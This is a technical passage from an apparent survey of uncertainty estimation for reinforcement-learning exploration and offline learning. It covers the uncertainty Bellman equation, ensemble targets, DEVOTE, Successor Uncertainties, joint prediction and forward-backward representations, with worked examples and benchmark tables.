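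Suppose one action ends the episode with a single uncertain reward of variance 1, and another starts a path of ten steps, each with an independent uncertain reward of variance 0.1. Without discounting, the value of each action has a variance of 1. But an exploration bonus that adds up standard deviations is 1 for the single reward and $10 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.16$ for the path. Since standard deviations shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries, the agent would have to try the path ten times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses were equal. In a simulation of this problem where the single reward was better, an agent that added standard deviations took much longer to discover this than one that added variances.

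The uncertainty Bellman equation adds variances in the same way that the ordinary Bellman equation adds rewards. With discounting, it reads

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, u(s',a').$$

Here $\nu$ is the local uncertainty about the reward and the next state, and $\bar P$ is the average transition probability under the posterior. In the eleven-state chain, $\nu$ is 1 at the last state and 0 elsewhere, so $u$ at the start is $0.9^{20} = 0.12$. An ensemble with separate targets would give the same variance, but the agent needs only one extra function to compute it this way.

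O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the solution is never smaller than the posterior variance of the Q-values, provided that rewards are bounded and the agent cannot return to a state within an episode. The solution can be much larger than this variance because $\nu$ multiplies the uncertainty about transitions by the square of the largest possible Q-value. To explore, the agent adds a random number with variance $u$ to each action's average value. It draws this number separately for each action, which ignores correlations between values. On Atari, replacing occasional random actions with this method improved a Deep Q-Network in 51 of 57 games.

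*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) replaces the bound with an equation whose solution is exactly the posterior variance. An example that reproduces the paper's figures shows why the bound still needed correcting after a 2020 version had tightened it. A robot starts in one room and reaches a second with probability $\delta$, which is 0.7 or 0.6. There it receives a reward of 100 with probability $\beta$, which is 0.5 or 0.4. All other outcomes give no reward, there is no discounting, and the four combinations of $\delta$ and $\beta$ are equally likely.

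The value of the second room is 50 or 40, with a variance of 25. The value of the start is $\delta$ times as much, so it is 35, 30, 28 or 24, with a variance of 15.7. The earlier equation adds two terms to get the variance at the start. Uncertainty about $\delta$ contributes 5.1, and the second room contributes its variance times the average chance of reaching it, $0.65 \times 25 = 16.3$. The total of 21.3 is 36% too high because multiplying a value by $\delta$ multiplies its variance by $\delta^2$, not $\delta$. The average of $\delta^2$ is 0.425, so the second room should contribute only 10.6.

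The new equation makes this correction in the local term,

$$u_{\text{local}}(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{a,s' \sim \pi,\bar P}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s' \sim \pi,P}\big[V^{P}(s')\big]\Big],$$

where $V^P$ is the value function if $P$ is the true transition model and $\bar V$ is its average over the posterior. The first part is the total variability of the next state's average value, and the second is the average amount that comes from chance. At the start in the example, the local term is −0.6. A negative local uncertainty looks odd, but it removes what the recursion would otherwise count too heavily. If transitions and policy are deterministic, the correction is zero and the 2020 bound is exact.

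In grid worlds that required long sequences of exploratory moves, the exact version had lower regret than both the earlier bound and the plain variance of an ensemble's Q-values. One of these grids let the agent return to earlier states, a case the proof does not cover.

This exactness does not carry over to neural networks. The estimated local uncertainty was often only about 0.001, too small to train a network on reliably, so Luis and colleagues use the variance of the ensemble's Q-values instead. But that variance already includes uncertainty from later steps, so adding it up along the path counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. In the eleven-state chain, their formula would give 1.08 at the start instead of 0.12. The substitute may still be useful as a signal, but it is an upper bound that becomes looser as the path gets longer.

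### A penalty that becomes a bonus

Agents that learn from a fixed dataset penalize uncertain actions instead. A popular way to do this is to train $N$ Q-networks, called critics, and give them all the lowest prediction as a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s',a').$$

If the critics' predictions are normally distributed, their minimum is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two critics, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with fifty. The number of critics therefore sets the degree of caution. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts caution only through the number of critics. Other methods share a target equal to the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

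In 2022, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that shared pessimistic targets can raise values instead of lowering them. They analyse very wide networks, which behave like linear models. Let $d_i$ be the vector of member $i$'s initial predictions at the next states and actions, minus whatever training on the data removes. The matrix $C$ describes how fitting each recorded input changes the predictions at those next inputs, and $B = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$ collects the effects of repeated updates. If a method subtracts one standard deviation, the penalties are

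$$\text{separate: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(B\,d_i)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[d_i^2\big]},$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. With separate targets, each member passes its own error through $B$ before the method computes the spread. A root of an average square cannot be negative, so this penalty always lowers the value. With shared targets, the method computes the spread first and passes the result through $B$, which can contain negative entries.

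If states share no features, all entries of $C$ are zero or positive. The shared penalty then adds standard deviations along the path, like the summed exploration bonus, and its only error is that it is too large. Negative entries arise when raising the prediction at one input lowers it at another. Suppose the data contain an action A that gives no reward and leads to an unfamiliar action U, for which the members' predictions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Another candidate action for the policy, E, has a feature vector that is almost the negative of A's. Each member's value for E is therefore the negative of its value for A, plus a small independent difference with standard deviation 0.1.

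With a shared target of mean minus standard deviation, U counts as −1, so every member learns a value of −0.9 for A. They all then predict about +0.9 for E, which turns the penalty on U into a bonus for E. Subtracting the remaining standard deviation still leaves 0.8. With separate targets, the members' values for A differ with a standard deviation of 0.9, and this spread carries over to their values for E, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.91. The cautious estimate for E is therefore −0.91.

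In their own construction, the researchers drew 30-dimensional states and actions from a normal distribution instead of hand-picking features. They built datasets of five episodes with five steps each and used linear Q-functions with a discount factor of 0.5. In 1,000 runs, after excluding those in which values could diverge, they found 221 with a bonus instead of a penalty for at least one next state and action. The fault therefore doesn't require a contrived example, although small random datasets are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

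Ghasemipour and colleagues' remedy, MSG, trains completely separate value networks on separate targets. It penalizes disagreement only when it updates the policy, which maximizes the mean of the networks' estimates minus four or eight standard deviations. For some datasets, MSG also needs a term that lowers the values of actions outside the data. The researchers explain that an ensemble cannot evaluate poor actions if the data contain only good ones.

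The clearest results come from mazes in which a four-legged robot must combine pieces of recorded paths into a route to a goal. The table gives scores out of 100 for two datasets per maze. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a strong method at the time, avoids evaluating actions outside the data.

| Maze and dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
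| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 networks, whether the shared target was the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation. The code for the three versions differed in only two lines, so sharing targets very likely caused the failure. The comparison with IQL is less conclusive because the researchers report results from the best settings for each task.

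The contrast was weaker on simpler locomotion tasks. With four networks, the shared minimum did as well as separate targets, while the shared mean minus standard deviation did worse than a single network. With 64 networks, the shared minimum became significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG stayed stable. Ensembles that need less compute because their members share most of their weights were competitive on some of these tasks but unreliable on the mazes. Nguyen and colleagues say their own network, whose members also share most weights, estimates uncertainty as well as a full ensemble. The maze results are a reason to test that claim on tasks where the agent has to combine paths.

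### Penalties on current benchmarks

Methods with shared minimum targets still score highly on locomotion tasks. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) collects published averages over nine D4RL datasets. SAC-N uses the shared minimum of a large ensemble. EDAC does the same and also trains the critics to respond differently to changes in the action. ReBRAC relies on additional regularization and careful tuning. All the memory figures except UNIQ's are estimates.

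| Method | Average score | Graphics memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 530 |
| SAC-N | 83.5 | 700 |
| UNIQ | 85.2 | 250 |
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 1,200 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 2,500 |

On one dataset, collected from a half-trained one-legged robot, SAC-N scored 40.8 and EDAC scored 101.7. A plausible reason is that critics trained on identical targets become too similar to disagree about unfamiliar actions, and EDAC's extra term counteracts this. EDAC's high average is consistent with the maze results, because learning from locomotion datasets involves much less combining of separate paths than learning to solve mazes.

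UNIQ trains more cautiously in states where its value networks disagree more, which it measures by dividing the standard deviation across the networks by a typical prediction error on held-out data. It also subtracts $\kappa$ standard deviations from its targets. After testing several values of $\kappa$, Upadhyay concludes that no single value suits every task. With $\kappa = 1$, the score was 77.4 on a two-legged walker but only 13.7 on a dataset of mixed quality for a one-legged robot.

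The same tests also cast doubt on whether this penalty helps at all. Scores on these two datasets were higher with $\kappa = 0$, at 82.5 and 58.1. Choosing $\kappa$ separately for each of four tasks raised the average score only from 57.7 to 59.4, with a single run per task. There is still no dependable way to choose the penalty's scale when the dataset is fixed.

### DEVOTE and three ways to lose uncertainty

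*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEVOTE, a method that aims to make value uncertainty work for exploration with neural networks. Its design responds to three faults the researchers found in existing methods.

The first fault is that randomized prior functions can fail to keep an ensemble uncertain where it has no data. In a one-dimensional test with three clusters of data, both a plain ensemble and one with ordinary random networks as priors became confident in the gaps between clusters, where their predictions were wrong. Small random networks were almost straight lines over this range. A straight line has only two free parameters, so an ensemble member that learns to cancel its prior at two clusters also cancels it everywhere between them.

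DEVOTE uses priors that vary more. Each is a sum of $m$ cosine waves with random frequencies $\omega_j$ and phases $b_j$:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

The designer sets a length scale $\ell$, and the prior's values at two inputs a distance $D$ apart then have a correlation of about $e^{-D^2/2\ell^2}$. If the only data point is a distance $D$ from an input, the exact posterior variance at that input is a fraction $1 - e^{-D^2/\ell^2}$ of the prior variance, which is 22% when $D = \ell/2$ and 98% when $D = 2\ell$.

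The researchers compared the priors on eight standard regression datasets, holding out the middle third of each along one variable. In the table below, detection is the chance that a badly predicted input from this gap gets higher uncertainty than a familiar input. The last column gives the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error.

| Ensemble | Detection | Correlation with error |
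|---|---|---|
| Trained on resampled data, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random networks as priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Cosine priors, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The ensemble with cosine priors was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is what an exploring agent mainly needs, but the ensemble without priors was better at indicating how large the error was.

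The second fault appears when a Q-function includes a prior. If member $i$ predicts $f_i + g_i$, where $g_i$ is fixed, temporal-difference training fits $f_i$ as if the reward were

$$\tilde r_i = r + \gamma\, g_i(s',a') - g_i(s,a).$$

The added terms are the negative of the artificial reward in Universal Value-Function Uncertainties. A perfect fit would cancel the prior on the data, but with an imperfect fit, these random differences act as reward and the resulting errors propagate back through the targets.

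DEVOTE avoids this by splitting each member's Q-value into four parts:

$$Q_i(s,a) = b(s,a) + g_i(s,a) + c_i(s,a) + h_i(s,a).$$

The prior $g_i$ stays fixed, and each of the other parts has its own target.

- The base network $b$ learns the ordinary Q-value from the real rewards, with target $r + \gamma\, b(s',a')$. All members share it.
- The corrector $c_i$ learns to cancel the prior, with target $-g_i(s,a)$. The residual $g_i + c_i$ is then close to 0 on familiar inputs and stays random elsewhere.
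- The propagation network $h_i$ collects residuals from later steps, with target $\gamma\,(g_i + c_i + h_i)(s',a')$.

The ordinary loss is the square of the sum of the three errors, so errors in different parts can cancel. The new loss squares each error before adding them, so they can't cancel. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that, for fixed targets and sufficiently flexible networks, a solution of the separated problem also solves the original one. In the eleven-state chain, if only the last state has a residual, $h_i$ at the start is 0.35 times that residual. The variance is again 12% because each member still has its own targets.

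The members share the base network, so they cannot disagree about a noisy reward that they have all been trained on. Their disagreement measures how well the data cover future states, as it does in Universal Value-Function Uncertainties.

To test the separated loss, the researchers froze a half-trained policy for swinging up a pole and compared the learned Q-values with actual returns. Uncertainty tracked errors and unfamiliar states better with the separated loss than with the ordinary loss at every length scale tested. On a simulated running cheetah, this held only for length scales of 2.5 or more. The ordinary loss overestimated values, most strongly when the priors varied rapidly, as one would expect if the prior leaks into the reward. With either loss, predictions were poor in some rarely visited regions.

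The version used for exploration also replaces the propagated residual with its absolute value, $|g_i + c_i|$, so positive and negative residuals on the same path no longer cancel. Over ten steps with independent normal residuals of variance 1 and no discounting, the signed sum has a standard deviation of 3.2, while the absolute values add up to 8 on average. Adding absolute values is close to adding standard deviations, which O'Donoghue and colleagues warned against. The change improved exploration in the maze and cheetah tests, but the estimate now measures reachable novelty instead of the variance of a Q-value.

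The third fault is loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new targets. Exploration makes it worse because regions stop being novel once visited, which changes what $h_i$ and the exploring policy have to learn. DEVOTE counters this with a soft reset every 250,000 steps, which averages the current weights of these two parts with fresh random ones. The base network keeps what it has learned about the task.

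In a U-shaped maze without rewards, agents with stronger resets covered more of the maze. An agent without resets stayed in the region it had explored, although it had not yet visited the other arm. The number of inactive neurons also grew without resets, but this doesn't fully explain the poor exploration, since moderate resets almost eliminated inactive neurons and the agent still explored too little.

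The complete agent has two policies. One maximizes $b$, and the other maximizes $b$ plus the average of $|g_i + c_i| + h_i$ over eight members and collects all the data. The tests compared this agent with an agent that explores only by random variation in its actions, random network distillation, Thompson sampling with randomized priors, and a bonus from a learned dynamics model. Each method had five runs per environment.

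| Environment | Steps | Measure | DEVOTE's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 50 × 50 cells | 500,000 | Share of states visited | Equal to the best alternative |
| Spiral maze | 5 million | Share of states visited | Best |
| Running cheetah | 5 million | Share of velocities visited | Best |
| Four-legged robot behind a wall | 40 million | Return | Best |
| Robot arm placing a cube | 40 million | Return | Best |

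The alternatives performed inconsistently across the tests. Thompson sampling did well in the spiral maze but helped little in the other two tests without rewards. Random network distillation was the only other method to reach the goal behind the wall, but with the robot arm it covered less space than random variation did. Removing parts of DEVOTE showed that soft resets mattered most in the maze, while the cosine priors and separated loss mattered most for the cheetah.

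DEVOTE had one advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose its length scale for each environment from four candidates after preliminary runs. The choice strongly affected coverage in the maze, where 1 was best, and for the cheetah, where 7.5 was best. A designer doesn't know the right value for a new environment in advance. All tests used compact state descriptions, for which distance between inputs is meaningful, and the same priors may not suit camera images.

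### Disagreement within a single agent

An agent with one learned model and one value function can compute several value estimates without training an ensemble. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2022) uses the model to predict $k$ steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the value function for the rest. Each $k$ gives another estimate of the same quantity. For example, the value function might give 0.45 for going right at the fork. If the model predicts that going right gives no reward and leads to a room the value function values at 0.8, the one-step estimate is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If the model then predicts a reward of 0.3 for the button, the two-step estimate is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. The standard deviation of the three estimates is 0.18.

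If the model and value function are both correct, all estimates agree, so disagreement shows that the model, the value function or both are wrong. In a grid world where the training data left out one corner, the estimates differed most around that corner, and using more steps spread the disagreement further from it. The estimates can also agree when the model and value function are both wrong, as when the model predicts no reward in an unvisited region and the value function predicts zero there. Filos and colleagues do not present the method as better than a trained ensemble, and its main advantage is that many agents already have a model and a value function.

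## Why separate variances do not determine good exploration

Separate variances don't show which Q-values rise and fall together. In Thompson sampling, the agent follows one random draw of its Q-values through a whole episode, so ignoring these correlations can do more harm in longer episodes.

### Twenty correct moves in a row

In *Successor Uncertainties*, Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) study a problem they call a binary tree. In each state, one action moves the agent UP to the next state, and the other moves it DOWN, which ends the episode without a reward. Which action moves the agent UP is chosen at random for each state. The only reward comes after $L$ moves UP in a row, so for $L = 20$ an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million episodes.

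Suppose an agent knows where every action leads and knows that DOWN gives no reward. It is uncertain only about the final reward, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under its posterior. Without discounting, the value of always going UP equals the final reward, so its variance is 1 in every state. The agent can draw Q-values with these variances in two ways.

- It can draw one final reward and calculate all Q-values from it. In half of the draws the reward is positive, and UP is then the best action in all 20 states.
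- It can draw the value of UP separately for each state. UP is then the best action in each state with probability 1/2, and in all 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

The means and variances are identical, but the first agent reaches the end in half of its episodes and the second almost never does. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives the correct variances in this example, but the exploration method built on it draws each value separately, so it behaves like the second agent.

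Janz and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three assumptions:

- The Q-values of different states and actions are independent.
- The distribution of each Q-value is symmetric.
- Within a state, the distributions for all actions have the same centre.

Reflecting all of a state's Q-values around their common centre turns every draw in which a given action has the highest value into one in which it has the lowest. By symmetry, these two outcomes are equally likely. They cannot both happen, so the action has the highest value with probability at most 1/2. Choices in different states are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the agent completes any given sequence of $L$ actions with probability at most $2^{-L}$. This bound holds whatever the variances are, so correcting them cannot raise the probability above it.

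Correct variances are not necessary for Thompson sampling either. Multiplying every Q-value in every draw by ten makes the variances a hundred times as large, but the best action in each draw stays the same. By contrast, an agent with an exploration bonus uses only means and variances. In the example, UP has a standard deviation of 1 and DOWN has 0, so any positive bonus makes the agent choose UP in every state.

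It is natural to assume equal centres while the agent has seen no reward. Unequal centres can help, but only if the difference is large. If the values are independent and normal with equal spread, the mean for UP must be 2.6 standard deviations higher in every state for the agent to finish 20 moves in half of its episodes.

One objection is that designers can create such differences with optimistic initial values. If every Q-value starts above the largest possible return, trying an action lowers its value and untried actions look better. Janz and colleagues reply that this effect can disappear quickly in neural networks, because training on one action can also lower the values of untried actions. They add that most recent neural network methods do not use optimistic initial values. Their reply describes what tends to happen in practice, and the proof does not cover optimistic agents.

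Some earlier benchmarks did not reveal the problem because the same action moved the agent forward in every state. Janz and colleagues show that a Bayesian Q-network with a single positive neuron solves a tree benchmark of this kind, of any length, in a median of one episode. A single random draw of its weights favours the same action in every state, so the network succeeds without using state information.

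### What each ensemble member preserves

An ensemble trained on separate targets captures the necessary correlations without anyone having to calculate a covariance, because each member is a complete Q-function whose values are consistent with one another. In the tree, member $i$ has its own estimate $R_i$ of the final reward, and its targets pass this estimate back to every earlier state. A member with a positive $R_i$ therefore chooses UP at every step. With ten members, the chance that at least one has a positive estimate is 99.9%.

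The agent loses this information if it keeps only a variance for each state and action. A tree with 20 states and two actions in each has 40 variances and 780 covariances between pairs of Q-values. An agent that drew new, independent Q-values using only the 40 variances would again succeed about once in a million episodes, even if the variances came from a perfect ensemble.

Correlations estimated from a small ensemble are imprecise. For two unrelated, normally distributed Q-values, the correlation across ten members has a standard error of 0.33, so some values will appear correlated by chance. Janz and colleagues note that the match with Thompson sampling holds if all members evaluate the same policy, whereas in Bootstrapped DQN each member evaluates the policy that its own Q-values favour.

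### Covariance from successor features

Successor Uncertainties, the method Janz and colleagues propose, calculates covariances between Q-values without an ensemble. It represents each state and action by a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ and assumes that the expected reward is $\phi(s,a) \cdot w$ for some unknown weights $w$. The successor features are the discounted sum of the feature vectors the agent expects to encounter from then on:

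$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

A network learns $\psi^\pi$ by temporal-difference training, with feature vectors in place of rewards. Bayesian linear regression on the observed rewards gives a posterior for $w$. If each weight has prior variance $\theta$ and the rewards have noise variance $\beta$, the covariance of the weights is

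$$\Sigma_w = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\theta} I + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

where the sum over past data is the feature covariance. The covariance between the Q-values of two inputs $x$ and $y$, each a state and an action, is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q(x), Q(y)\big) = \psi(x)^\top\, \Sigma_w\, \psi(y).$$

Two Q-values are correlated if the futures they describe share features whose rewards are uncertain.

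A tree with two moves shows the effect. Let each state-action pair have its own feature, let $\theta = \beta = 1$, and let the successor features describe a policy that acts at random. The agent has never tried UP in the second state, has tried every other action four times, and has seen no reward. The reward for each tried action has a variance of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, and the reward for the untried action has a variance of 1. The value of UP in the first state includes half of each reward in the second state, so its covariance is 0.5 with the value of UP in the second state and 0.1 with the value of DOWN there.

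Therefore, when the first UP looks good in a draw, the second UP tends to look good too. The agent goes UP twice in 32% of draws, compared with 25% if the values were independent. In their tree experiments, Janz and colleagues used $\theta = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.001$. With these settings, the untried reward outweighs all others, and the agent goes UP twice in almost 50% of draws.

They also prove that, after a period of random exploration, an agent that has gone UP so far is more likely than not to go UP again. For a state visited $N$ times, the chance that this fails shrinks exponentially with $N$, and by their bound it is at most about 3% after 20 visits. This guarantee is weak, because an agent that goes UP with probability 51% at each move would succeed in only 1.4 of every million episodes on a tree with 20 moves. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

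In the tree experiments, the uncertainty Bellman equation and a Q-network with a Bayesian last layer did no better than random actions. Successor Uncertainties and Bootstrapped DQN both learned the best policy on large trees, but Bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation, with 250 training steps per episode instead of 10. The settings selected for Bootstrapped DQN used no prior functions, and all ten networks trained on the same data, so different initial weights were enough to send some of them in the right direction.

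On the grids that Osband and colleagues had used to test randomized prior functions, the method's learning time grew roughly as $L^{2.5}$ with grid size $L$, compared with $L^3$ for the ensemble with prior functions.

The Atari results are now mainly of historical interest. A score of 1 in the table is human level, and there were 49 games.

| Method | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
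| Successor Uncertainties | 2.09 | 38 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 1.60 | 33 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | 1.07 | 25 |
| Deep Q-Network with occasional random actions | 1.00 | 24 |

Successor Uncertainties scored higher than Bootstrapped DQN on 36 games, but better exploration does not clearly explain the lead. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, Successor Uncertainties scored 0, while Bootstrapped DQN scored 100 and the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 499. But in Venture, which is also hard to explore, Successor Uncertainties scored 1,422 and Bootstrapped DQN scored 213.

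An important limitation is that the method treats transitions as known, since it learns one estimate of $\psi$ and models uncertainty only in $w$. Suppose a lever always leads to the same room, but the agent thinks that room is equally likely to be one worth 1 or one worth 0, and it knows both rooms' rewards. The value of pulling the lever has an epistemic variance of 0.25, but the method's estimate is almost zero because $\Sigma_w$ is close to zero for both rooms. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate uncertainty for this reason.

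### Judging an agent by its joint predictions

Covariances between Q-values are hard to check, because nobody observes a Q-value directly. Outcomes are observable, and Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, argue that researchers should judge uncertainty by how well a model predicts several outcomes jointly. For an ensemble of $M$ members, the joint probability of outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_\tau$ at inputs $x_1, \dots, x_\tau$ is

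$$\hat P(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\; \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_m(y_t \mid x_t).$$

The formula multiplies each member's predictions across inputs, then averages these products over members. Averaging the predictions at each input first and then multiplying the averages would make the outcomes independent, like the separate draws in the tree.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this changes a decision. A service recommends two films to a viewer and succeeds if the viewer enjoys at least one. The viewer belongs to one of two equally likely types.

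| Film | Chance that type 1 enjoys it | Chance that type 2 enjoys it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

C and D have higher averages than A and B, and recommending them succeeds 87% of the time. Recommending A and B succeeds almost always, because every viewer enjoys one of them. If we treated the films as independent, we would calculate a success rate of 75% for A and B.

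Osband and colleagues prove that a model can have a small error on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small joint error guarantees nearly optimal decisions. Wen and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most $\sqrt{2d}$ if the joint prediction differs from the exact posterior's by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of $d$ nats. A divergence of 0.005 nats limits the expected loss to 0.1, but at 0.5 nats or more the bound is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway.

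For repeated choices among $K$ actions, their bound on the average regret per step includes the term $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of future outcomes per action that the agent predicts jointly. With ten actions, this term falls to 0.1 only when $\tau$ reaches 5,000. The theory supports joint prediction as a criterion but doesn't show that a test with ten predictions is enough.

Experiments give some support to such a test. In the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues let agents choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions by Thompson sampling. Regret after 50,000 steps was strongly correlated with the error on ten joint predictions, but not significantly with the error on single predictions. The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence, because the agents' errors on single predictions hardly differed.

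The test also needs changes for high-dimensional inputs. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that joint predictions at randomly chosen inputs become uninformative as the number of input dimensions grows. This is probably because random inputs then have too little in common for their outcomes to be related. The paper instead bases each joint prediction on a random pair of inputs.

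*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) points out that the test applies only to models that define a joint distribution. An ensemble defines one, but separate variances for each input do so only if the designer adds an assumption such as independence.

Joint prediction does not require a full ensemble. Osband and colleagues propose the epinet, a small network that takes a larger network's features and a random vector as input and adds its output to the larger network's prediction. Each random vector acts like an ensemble member with its own randomized prior function. On ImageNet, a standard image dataset, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed the network's predictions for individual images.

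### Worst cases across several actions

Correlations also matter for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, because its policy may divide probability among several actions. Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic, the method in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, evaluates a policy by its worst expected value over a set of plausible Q-value vectors. The shape of the set determines whether correlations between the actions' Q-values affect this evaluation.

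The simplest set is a box, which lets each action's value vary separately between the lowest and highest critic. The worst vector in the box gives every action its lowest value, even if these values come from different critics. This is exactly the minimum over critics that SAC-N uses. A second option is the convex hull, which contains only the critics' vectors and weighted averages of them. The third is an ellipsoid built from the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the critics' vectors. If $\pi$ is the vector of action probabilities and $\Upsilon$ the ellipsoid's radius, the worst expected value is

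$$\pi \cdot \mu - \Upsilon \sqrt{\pi^\top \Sigma\, \pi}.$$

The table compares two pairs of critics for a policy that chooses each of two actions half the time. The values in the last column are the same for the convex hull and for an ellipsoid that just covers both critics.

| Critics' values for the two actions | Variance for each action | Worst value, box | Worst value, convex hull or ellipsoid |
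|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the critics differ on which action is good but all give the mixed policy a value of 0.5. The box does not reflect this agreement. The variances are the same in both rows, so a penalty based on them alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

These sets describe correlations between actions in one state, so they do not link values along a path. All critics also train on the same target. The paper warns that its loss allows the critics to become identical, which would reduce the set to a single point. It recommends preventing this with prior functions, early stopping or similar measures.

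The next table shows scores on the smallest datasets, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100. The ellipsoid covers 90% of the critics.

| Task | Box (SAC-N) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| CartPole | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 |

With 100 times as much data, the differences nearly vanished on every task except LunarLander, where the ellipsoid scored 104 and the box scored 98.

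Correlations probably explain only part of the gain. The box contains the convex hull, so its worst value is never higher than the hull's, and the 90% ellipsoid also leaves out the most extreme critics. The convex hull uses the joint spread too, but on LunarLander it gained only 5 points over the box, while the ellipsoid gained 28. A fairer comparison would use a box narrowed to the same degree of caution, which the paper does not include.

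A version with an epinet calculates the ellipsoid directly, without an ensemble. It took 0.10 seconds per training epoch on LunarLander, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N and 0.56 for the ellipsoid from an ensemble. On five Atari games, it scored 5 to 20 points higher than SAC-N. It came first in only two of the games, each time by 2 points, which is less than the variation between its three runs.

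## The covariance of learned representations across members

Successor Uncertainties treats transitions as known and models uncertainty only in the rewards. An agent that explores before it receives a reward function must instead learn where its actions lead. Forward-backward representations store this knowledge as vectors, so disagreement about it among ensemble members is a representation covariance.

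### One representation for every task

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced forward-backward representations so that an agent could act well on any reward function without further training. They start from the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$. It separates the environment from the task, because the Q-value for any reward function $r$ is a weighted sum of rewards:

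$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s').$$

A table of these visits for every policy would be far too large. The method instead approximates each entry by the inner product of two learned vectors with $d$ entries:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s').$$

The forward representation $F$ summarizes the future after an action, and the backward representation $B$ encodes a target state. Substituting the approximation into the sum gives

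$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \sum_{s'} r(s')\,B(s').$$

The task vector $z_r$ encodes the reward function and also selects the policy, because $\pi_z$ takes the action that maximizes $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$. If the approximation is exact, the policy for $z_r$ always takes the best action according to its own Q-values, so it is optimal for $r$.

At the fork with two buttons, let $B$ be $(1,0)$ for pressing the left button and $(0,1)$ for pressing the right one. The robot presses a button one step after leaving the fork, so $F$ is $(0.9, 0)$ for going left and $(0, 0.9)$ for going right. If a designer later assigns a reward of 0.5 to the left button and 1 to the right one, the task vector is $(0.5, 1)$ and the Q-values are 0.45 and 0.9. A different reward function would change only the task vector.

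The agent can learn $F$ and $B$ without rewards because the successor measure obeys its own Bellman equation. It learns from recorded transitions by temporal-difference training, with random task vectors to cover many policies. In large environments, an average over the dataset replaces the sum in $z_r$. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier report in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) that agents trained this way on a good dataset reached 85% of the performance of agents trained directly on each task's rewards.

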